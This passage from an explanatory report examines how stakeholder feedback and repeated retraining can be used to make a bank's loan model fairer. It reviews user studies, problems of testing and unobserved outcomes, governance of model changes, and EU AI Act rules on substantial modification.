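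Taka and colleagues also trained a personal model on each participant's feedback. When they used only the "unfair" labels, feedback from about a quarter of participants worsened the selection-rate ratio for gender, and most of this group's feedback also worsened it for marital status and age. Some participants' feedback appeared to improve none of the fairness measures for any of the three features. Participants' age, gender and ethnicity did not explain the differences.

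The results for individual people are rough. Fairness figures jumped up and down with each added judgement, so the researchers averaged them over all the versions of the model a person had produced so far. Averaging smooths out the jumps but understates any steady improvement. If a person's feedback raised the ratio evenly from 0.66 to 0.76, the average would be only 0.71.

### Feedback from people who saw the figures change

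Taka and colleagues described participants in the first study as "flying blind". In the second study, 66 people used a screen much closer to the dashboard Flores proposed. Whenever a participant marked a decision unfair or changed a weight, the software retrained that person's model and updated its accuracy, selection-rate ratio and average odds gap. Participants could undo their latest change. They again had 20 minutes, but this time for 100 applications, and they could no longer mark decisions as fair.

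The researchers later pooled this feedback too, and tested the retrained models on 1,000 applications.

| | Before | Unfair labels only | Labels and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Selection-rate ratio, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Selection-rate ratio, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Selection-rate ratio, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Average odds gap, gender | 14 points | 16 | 20 |
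| Average odds gap, marital status | 24 points | 23 | 24 |
| Average odds gap, age | 34 points | 39 | 42 |

The average odds gap for gender grew by 17% of its starting value with labels alone and by 46% with labels and weights. Both figures for age also got worse with both methods. Marital status was the exception, with small improvements in three of its four results. The selection-rate ratio for gender stayed above 0.80 with labels alone but fell to 0.78 with labels and weights. Taka and colleagues consider the gender results still fair because the ratio stayed above 0.80, which is true only for the first method.

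These results don't show that seeing the figures made people's feedback worse, because the models, the screens and the choice of applications also differed. The first model was trained on 70,000 applications and the second on 10,000. The second also started out fairer, so it had less room to improve. To isolate the effect of the figures, researchers would have to start everyone with the same model and show the figures to a random half of the participants.

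The second study's results are also less certain because its test set was smaller, with only 1,000 applications. A 2-point rise in the average odds gap for gender could be chance, but the fall in the age ratio from 0.68 to 0.53 is much less likely to be.

### Why the feedback and the figures diverged

Many participants were not trying to improve the figures on the screen. Before the 66 participants started, Taka and colleagues asked them how they would judge fairness in lending. Thirty-one said that people should be treated the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group. The researchers matched this answer to counterfactual fairness, a metric that the screen did not show. Another 25 wanted to avoid disproportionate harm to protected groups, which is closer to what the screen showed, and nine wanted similar people to receive similar treatment.

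Pooled feedback also had little effect on counterfactual fairness, the most popular standard. When the researchers calculated it afterwards, it had changed by less than 2% in either direction. Participants may have found it hard to improve a metric they could not see, and many did not rely on the ones displayed. When asked how they had checked fairness, 36 mentioned the selection-rate ratio and 29 the average odds gap, while 35 said they had looked through applications and judged intuitively.

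Some participants probably considered whether the applicant could afford the loan. In the first study, people often changed the weights on car ownership, employment and income, and those who changed the weight on income raised it to about four times its original value on average. Taka and colleagues infer that affordability may have been part of what people meant by fairness. An earlier loan experiment by some of the same researchers provides more direct evidence. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) asked 388 people how they had assessed the decisions, and 26% mentioned affordability.

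Feedback about affordability can easily widen the gap between groups. If a participant objects to the bank approving large loans for people with low incomes, and group B has lower incomes, retraining on the flipped labels will make the model reject more applicants from group B. The model becomes fairer by the participant's standard but less fair by the dashboard's. This might also explain the worse figures for age, if younger applicants earned less, but neither study tested this.

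The task was also tiring. In the second study, participants rated mental demand and effort at about 17 on a workload scale that normally runs to 20 or 21. Twenty-one people described the screen as complex or confusing, and 17 complained of too much information or too little time, although 11 found it clear and easy. Taka and colleagues suggest allowing at least an hour. A simpler screen may reduce the effort only partly, because deciding whether a stranger deserves a loan takes thought however the case is presented. Nakao and colleagues showed no fairness metrics, and their participants still rated mental demand and effort higher than time pressure or frustration.

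### Pooled models and personal models

Taka and colleagues showed everyone the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same ones. If 30 people object to one rejection, each person's own model is trained on one flipped label, but the pooled data contains 30 copies of it. People who judged the decision fair have no influence if the software uses only complaints. If it also uses their judgments, the same application can appear in the training data with opposite answers.

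In the second study, pooling made a large difference to the average odds gap. A plus sign here means that the gap grew.

| | Pooled model | Average of the personal models |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, unfair labels only | +17% | +6% |
| Gender, labels and weights | +46% | +5% |
| Age, unfair labels only | +13% | −5% |
| Age, labels and weights | +24% | −7% |

For age, the personal models reduced the gap on average, while the pooled model increased it. The personal models were not better on every measure, since their selection-rate ratio for age also fell, by about 6% or 7%. Their results varied widely too. With labels and weights, most of them greatly reduced the average odds gap for age, but a few greatly increased it.

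Nakao and colleagues found, by contrast, that pooling people's feedback helped. Their model, trained on 700 loan decisions from a financial company, approved foreigners at 0.72 times the rate for citizens. Of the 388 participants, 230 suggested new weights, for an average of about four applications each. When the researchers averaged all the suggestions, the ratio rose to 0.81, just above the legal benchmark. When they applied each person's suggestions separately, those of 115 people raised the ratio and those of the other 115 lowered it.

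How the feedback was pooled may explain part of the contrast. Averaging weights cancels out changes people disagree on, whereas adding everyone's complaints to the training data gives more weight to the most common ones. Either way, the pooled model mostly reflects what participants have in common, which may not be what the fairness metric measures.

Nakao and colleagues' improvement is weaker evidence than the ratio suggests. They recalculated the decisions on the same 300 applications that participants had seen, rather than training a new model, so nobody knows whether the new weights would have been fairer to other applicants. The ratio can also rise when a model rejects more citizens without approving any more foreigners. This may have happened here, because 58% of the decisions that participants marked unfair were approvals of citizens, and only 14% were rejections of foreigners.

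The result also depended on who took part. The researchers grouped participants by how their countries score on a standard set of cultural measures, such as tolerance of uncertainty. Every group's pooled suggestions raised the ratio, but the new values ranged from 0.79 to 0.89. Some groups would therefore have left the model just below the benchmark, and others well above it.

The bank could not use a different loan model for each participant, but it could train personal models before pooling the feedback to see whose would worsen which figure. Deciding how to act on the results is harder. Taka and colleagues suggest ignoring consistently bad feedback, some of which might come from people who want to make the model less fair, but they point out that what counts as bad depends on the metric. If the bank drops everyone who worsens the selection-rate ratio, it will also drop people who sincerely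 hold another view of fairness, and the remaining feedback will support the metric the bank started with.

### Experts and repeated rounds

People who know a field well might give better feedback than people judging loans for the first time. Three experiments from 2025 let health professionals retrain a model several times, but none measured gaps in decisions between patient groups.

In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025), Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert asked 74 doctors, nurses and other health workers to make a diabetes model more accurate by improving its training data. Half chose which features and ranges of values to keep, while the other half could only select from automatic corrections. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model repeatedly. Of the participants with manual control, 84% beat the original accuracy, compared with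 67% of those using automatic corrections.

Single attempts failed more often. On average, 71% of attempts in the manual group and 51% in the automatic group improved accuracy, and some participants grew sceptical when their changes made the model worse. The researchers recommend letting users return to earlier versions and having colleagues approve changes. A bank should also test the final version on new cases, as it should when choosing from many trained models, because the good score may have been luck.

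*Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment in which 35 health professionals added artificial patient records for groups with too few real ones. The participants chose the groups and corrected or deleted implausible records, such as those combining a very low body weight with high blood pressure. They could retrain the model as often as they liked within 30 minutes. Accuracy rose for 24 people and fell for none, and 31 improved the representation of small groups. An automatic search also raised accuracy, but by less than the participants did on average. The people who succeeded had corrected more diagnostic measurements, where medical knowledge matters most.

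Better representation does not guarantee fairer decisions. The main measure divided the number of records in each group by the number in the largest group. If the bank had 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B, group B would score 0.67. Adding 200 invented applicants to group B would raise its score to 1, but the model might still reject good payers far more often in group B than in group A.

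The third experiment comes closest to Flores's idea of letting ordinary users inspect a model while experts apply the changes, though it gave the users more power. In *MEDebiaser*, Shi, Yao and colleagues (2025) paired six physicians with six engineers. The physicians looked at images of the ear, outlined the areas that the model should have used, and started each round of retraining themselves. After each round, they saw how many predictions were right and wrong, while the engineers could check more detailed measures to make sure the model still worked.

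In a separate test on chest X-rays, Shi and colleagues retrained a model on 100 images that physicians had outlined. The model's detection rate for one rare condition rose from 31% to 38%, compared with 32% when they used the same images without the outlines. Only 16% of its alarms for that condition were correct, so it was still far from reliable. In this work, "bias" means that a model neglects rare conditions or confuses conditions that often occur together, not that it treats groups of patients unequally.

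All three experiments used prototypes and lasted a single session. Comparable evidence from 2026, or from systems in daily use, is hard to find. At a real bank, complaints would arrive over months, and each new version of the model would change who got a loan and therefore whose repayments the bank could learn from.

### Trust after giving feedback

Giving feedback can also change what people think of a model. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 online workers checked whether a program had found the human faces in 90 photographs. About half corrected its mistakes by drawing and deleting boxes, and believed the program would learn from this between rounds. The others only said whether each result was right.

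The program was a simulation, and people's corrections did not affect it. Over three rounds, its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%, with the same total number of mistakes in all three cases. People who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate than people who did not, even when it was improving. The difference in trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the effort of fixing a mistake makes it easier to remember.

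The healthcare experiments did not find this drop. Trust rose by about 7% in *Explanatory Debiasing* and did not change significantly in the experiment with 74 health workers. Those participants chose their own changes and could see real results, whereas Honeycutt and colleagues required a response to every photograph. The designs also differed, because the healthcare researchers compared the same people before and after the task and had no group that used the system without giving feedback. Familiarity alone could therefore have raised trust.

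All of these experiments asked people how much they trusted a system but did not measure whether they relied on it appropriately. Less trust would help a loan officer who accepts everything the model recommends, but an officer who spends all week correcting its errors could start to reject good recommendations too. Honeycutt and colleagues propose warning people when they have focused disproportionately on one type of case. The bank could do this by showing officers the model's correct recommendations alongside the ones they had to fix.

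## Why repeated adjustment is hard to build into model construction

In Taka and colleagues' second study, the software retrained a participant's model after every complaint. A bank making real loans cannot work that way. Suppose a loan officer sees the 15-point true-positive gap on the dashboard and asks the technicians to "reduce the gap for group B". Training a new loan model may take them a few minutes, but finding out what to change, whether the change worked and whether the bank may release the new model takes much longer.

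### Turning the request into a change

The request includes a group and a direction but no method. In the SPATIAL design by Ottun and colleagues, human feedback goes directly into the pipeline, the series of steps from collecting data to running the finished model, so someone has to choose which step to apply it to. The best choice depends on what causes the gap.

| Possible cause | Matching change |
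|---|---|
| Staff wrote off late loans sooner in group B | Data: correct the repayment records |
| The form reveals little about people with short credit histories | Features: add rent payments |
| Group B is smaller, so its errors count for less in training | Training: give its errors more weight |
| The model ranks group B well but scores everyone in it too low | Threshold or scores: correct the scores |

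Lowering the threshold for group B could shrink the gap whatever its cause. But if the repayment records are wrong, the bank would keep training on false defaults, and later versions of the model would have the same problem.

The officer may also have meant a different gap, such as the one in approval rates. *AI Application Operations* recommends that, before building anything, teams state the intended outcome, the early measurements that stand in for it, and the limits that must hold. For this request, the technicians might write, "Cut the true-positive gap from 15 points to below 5, with accuracy of at least 77% and robust accuracy of at least 70%." The officer can then object before anyone trains a model.

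Some organisations are not ready for even this much. The framework uses Microsoft's five-level scale of how well organisations manage machine learning, where reproducible training first appears at level three. Below that level, technicians may be unable to rebuild the current model, so they cannot tell whether a better figure comes from their change or from another difference in the data or settings.

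### Measuring everything else again

Improving one property can worsen another, so the technicians have to repeat every measurement, even for properties nobody complained about. Many organisations would miss some of the damage. A review that *AI Application Operations* cites found that most monitoring covers technical measures such as speed, accuracy and drift, but seldom covers fairness or privacy.

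Measuring more properties also produces more false alarms. Suppose the dashboard has one figure for each of Flores's thirteen qualities, and each figure has a 5% chance of appearing to get worse when nothing has changed. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The bank should decide before testing which figures can block a release and how much worse they must get to do so. Otherwise, its staff will have to debate about half of its harmless changes.

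Some side effects of an adjustment appear in other systems. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) imagines a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first program's maker recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The same score now means something different, so the alarms may work less well even though their own program hasn't changed. Likewise, if the bank also uses its loan scores to set interest rates, the technicians have to test the pricing program before they change the scores.

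### Test data that wears out

One of many new versions may score best by luck, as may happen when the bank chooses among stored models. If the technicians train 20 versions that are no fairer than the current model, and the measurement errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will typically be 8 points instead of 15. The officer will then believe the technicians have met about half of the request.

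The bank would probably test all 20 versions on the same applicants, so their errors would be correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the false improvement would shrink to about 3.6 points. Repeated adjustment can enlarge it again, because each round starts from the version that happened to do best on those applicants. Choosing versions by their test results is enough to cause this, even if none of them is trained on the test data.

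Testing the chosen version on fresh applicants removes this bias, but each test uses up about 1,000 applicants with known outcomes, and only 200 of them are members of group B who repaid.

A protected test set lasts longer because the technicians cannot see its records and can ask only limited questions about them, such as whether a version passes. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that answers such questions. The program calculates a figure on both the working data and the protected data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the working figure, which reveals very little about the protected records. If they disagree, it returns the protected figure with random noise added. The test set can then stay reliable for many more questions, but the noise makes the answers less exact, which is a serious drawback for a group with only 200 repayers.

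### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

To reduce the gap, the bank has to approve people in group B whom the current model rejects, but it has no repayment records for them.

In group B, a real bank would know the outcomes of only the 160 people it approved, of whom 130 repaid. The true-positive rate is 130 divided by the number of people in the group who would repay, including an unknown number of the 240 rejected applicants. The rate could be anywhere from 35%, if all 240 would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. For group A, the same calculation gives a range of 57% to 100%. The bank could not rule out, from its own loans alone, that the gap favours group B.

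Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as similar applicants who got loans. That assumption fails if loan officers turned people down for good reasons that the form does not record.

The bank could instead approve some rejected applicants at random and see whether they repay. Suppose it approves a tenth of them, 24 in each group. On average, 15 of the 48 repay and 33 default. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses six, the experiment costs 183 units, while the bank's 520 ordinary loans earn only 30 units in total. The bank would learn that group B's true-positive rate is probably between about 54% and 82%. The 33 people who default would also have worse credit records than if the bank had turned them down.

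Smaller loans would reduce the cost. The bank could concentrate on applicants just below the threshold, as long as it records each person's chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards. It could also buy records of how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but those records leave out anyone those lenders also rejected.

### Models that change their own data

Once the new model is in use, it affects who applies and how they fill in the form. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the standard account of this problem in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary training looks for the model θ with the lowest average error on a fixed set of data. In their account, the data depends on the model in use, so they write it as D(θ). A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again:

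θ = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ)

Suppose the bank requires a minimum amount of savings, and some applicants borrow from relatives to reach it on the day they apply. The higher the requirement, the more they borrow, so the bank has to raise it again to separate real savers from the rest. If the best requirement for the next quarter is €1,000 plus half of the current one, a bank that starts at €1,000 moves to €1,500, €1,750 and €1,875, and eventually settles at €2,000. If applicants react more strongly, and the best requirement is €1,000 plus 1.2 times the current one, the bank moves to €2,200, €3,640 and €5,368, and keeps raising the requirement without ever settling.

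Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitably smooth and curved loss functions, repeated retraining approaches a single stable model if ε < γ ÷ β. Here ε is how strongly the data responds to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but it may still not be a good one, because a different model, perhaps one that ignores savings, might produce data that is easier to predict from.

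A fairness adjustment can also change the group it is meant to help. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) simulated one round of lending, using US credit scores from 2003 for Black and white borrowers. Repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points, and defaulting lowered it by 150. A loan therefore raised the expected score only if the borrower had more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times as much, the lender was stricter with everyone and the average did not fall. Requiring equal true-positive rates did not lower the average in either case.

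The same score changes can be applied to three versions of the bank's model.

| Version | Group B repayers approved | Group B non-repayers approved | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 130 | 30 | +13 points |
| Equal error rates | 160 | 40 | +15 points |
| Equal approval rates | 175 | 65 | +8 points |

None of the versions lowers the average, but group B gains least from the version that approves the most people. How the technicians interpret "reduce the gap" therefore affects the applications the bank will receive next year. The European Parliament and Council singled out systems with such feedback loops, where outputs influence later inputs, when they allowed deployers to use sensitive data to correct bias.

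### Who may propose, approve and reverse a change

The officer's request was honest, but other requests may not be. A broker could ask all his clients to mark their rejections as unfair, and a model that retrains on complaints would learn to approve people like them. A feedback button therefore gives attackers another way to manipulate the model. Honest feedback can also do damage, as the retraining experiments showed.

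The bank can limit both risks by giving different people the power to propose, approve and reverse a change. Anyone affected by the model should be able to propose one, but the bank should investigate each complaint before using it as training data. The technician who builds a new version should not be the person who approves it. Reversal has to be quicker, so one employee on duty could be allowed to restore the last approved version, but not to install a new one. The bank also needs to record who asked for each change, who approved it and which data went into it. Otherwise, nobody can remove the broker's complaints after discovering them.

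The EU's voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models divides responsibility in a similar way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that these companies must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the bank, a board committee could oversee the risk, the head of lending could own it, the compliance team could monitor it and the internal auditors could provide assurance. The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without these resources, the bank would create the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues describe.

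### Adjusting a model that another company owns

In the example so far, the technicians could change any part of the model. Suppose instead that the bank uses another company's language model to read applicants' bank statements and produce the repayment score. The bank cannot inspect the model's training data or retrain it from scratch. It can still rewrite the model's instructions, correct the scores afterwards, move its own threshold or, if the supplier allows it, train the model further on the bank's examples.

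An update from the supplier can undo these adjustments. Say the bank has lowered group B's threshold from 50% to 45%, which raised approvals in the group from 160 to 200. The supplier then releases a new version of the language model that scores everyone in group B 5 points lower. The 40 people who benefited from the lower threshold now fall below it, and approvals return to 160. The bank won't know why the gap has returned unless it records which version of the model produced each score.

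European law gives the bank some help. Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

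However, Schnurr finds that the Act says little about how companies should notify one another of modifications. The bank's contract would have to cover this, for example by requiring notice of each update, time to test it and continued access to the old version in the meantime. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

Further training raises the question of who is legally responsible for the result. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission presumes a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A bank that trains such a model on a few thousand loan files would stay far below that threshold. But the threshold applies only to the duties of model providers, and the bank can still be the provider of the high-risk lending system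 it has built around the model.

### When a change needs a new assessment

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. A "substantial modification" makes the system legally new, so the provider has to assess it again. As Schnurr explains, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the bank bought its loan model and then substantially modified it, the bank would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

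EU rules and guidance limit the burden of the assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit, carry it out themselves without an outside body. EU product guidance also lets a company skip tests of anything the modification does not affect.

The harder question is which changes count. Schnurr describes a hiring system that raises the same problem as the officer's request. The employer periodically retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, which may have the side effect of slightly shifting its performance between demographic groups. In another version, the employer uses the supplier's settings screen to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr does not think the Act gives a clear answer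 in either case.

He suggests that regulators could ask whether a change significantly affects properties such as bias or robustness. Oddly, the bank could trigger that test by deliberately reducing bias. The test in EU product guidance is whether a change creates a different hazard or raises the risk, so improvements would be less likely to trigger it. The Commission must issue guidelines on the subject, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, and was still preparing them in June 2026.

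Schnurr warns that a broad definition would discourage companies from improving their systems. His paper appeared in a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition. But he also sees the opposite danger, that a provider could transform a system through many small updates, none of them substantial alone. He suggests a periodic check of their combined effect as a possible remedy.

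Providers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning changes in the original assessment, because the Act's definition leaves those changes out. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that automatic changes to systems that keep learning after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

### Plans for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed version of this idea. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with a new device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

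In the three parts of a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, sets out how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The testing part includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, according to another firm, Ballard Spahr (2025), and they must stay within the device's intended use. They can include better performance for a defined group of patients, which is close to what the loan officer wants. The plan must also specify whether updates are automatic or manual, how often they may happen, and whether they apply at all sites or only some.

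The FDA's guidance is not binding and does not cover lending, but the bank could write a similar plan for its European assessment:

- **Changes:** technicians may retrain the model by hand every quarter, using the same inputs, and adjust the weight on group B's errors.
- **Method:** they release a version only if it lowers the true-positive gap on protected test data and keeps accuracy at 77% or more and robust accuracy at 70% or more.
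- **Impact:** the bank expects up to 30 more good loans and 10 more defaults per thousand applicants, and limits the size of the riskiest loans.

The officer's request would fit this plan, but a request to use rent payments or to switch to another definition of fairness would fit only if the bank had anticipated it. The plan therefore handles routine corrections better than it handles concerns the designers had not considered, which are what make stakeholder feedback valuable. An American device maker also has to convince a regulator that its plan is sound, whereas a European lender would assess its own.

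### Older systems and the incentive to leave them alone

If a private bank's credit-scoring system is already in use when the high-risk rules begin on 2 December 2027, the rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council made an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

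This rule was criticized before lawmakers adopted it. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, as saying that a hiring system released before the deadline could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, called the rule a loophole and warned that companies would rush their riskiest systems to market.

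The rule also gives companies a reason not to improve those systems. The bank stays outside the high-risk rules if it leaves its old model and the 15-point gap alone, but it may have to meet all of them if it redesigns the model to help group B. Planning the change in advance may not help, because an older system has no original assessment under the Act that could have included the plan.

The strength of this incentive depends on what counts as a significant change of design. Recital 177 of the Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the same uncertainty applies. A small threshold change might not qualify, which could encourage the bank to choose the quickest repair even when the cause is in the data. Leaving an unfair model in place also carries legal risk, because anti-discrimination and data-protection law apply to old and new models alike.

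### A release procedure and its costs

*AI Application Operations* recommends releasing a system in stages, with thresholds set beforehand that it must meet to reach the next one. The thresholds are provisional, because an organisation learns the system's true value only when people use it. For the request about group B, the procedure could look like this:

| Step | Main cost |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the target, the limits and who asked | A few hours for the officer, the technicians and the compliance team |
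| 2. Find the cause, and check the change against the approved plan | Days of analysis, and a new assessment if the change is substantial |
| 3. Train several versions and compare them on the working data | Little computing for a loan model, but much more for a large one |
| 4. Test the chosen version once on protected data | About 1,000 applicants with known outcomes |
| 5. Have someone who did not build the version approve it | Delay, and the salary of a second expert |
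| 6. Run it beside the old model without using its decisions | Weeks of running two models, with no new information about repayment |
| 7. Use it for a random tenth of applicants | Good payers in the other nine-tenths still face the old model |
| 8. Extend it to everyone, keep measuring and keep the old version ready | Staff on duty, storage, and losses on any random approvals |

The bank may not be able to confirm in step 4 that the new version meets the target. If the new version approves 80% of repayers in both groups, a test on 1,000 applicants measures the gap between the groups with a margin of error of about 7 points. Even a measured gap of zero would not show that the true gap is below 5 points. The bank would need either about 1,850 applicants or a less ambitious target.

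Step 7 limits the damage from a bad version but delays the benefit of a good one. The equal-error model would approve 30 more of group B's good payers per thousand applicants. While only a tenth of applicants get the new model, about 27 of those 30 are still rejected. The bank could shorten this stage for a change its plan already covers, and it should skip the whole procedure when restoring an earlier version after an attack.

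If the bank needs a year to learn who has repaid, it can complete only about one round of adjustment and checking a year, however quickly its technicians can train a model.
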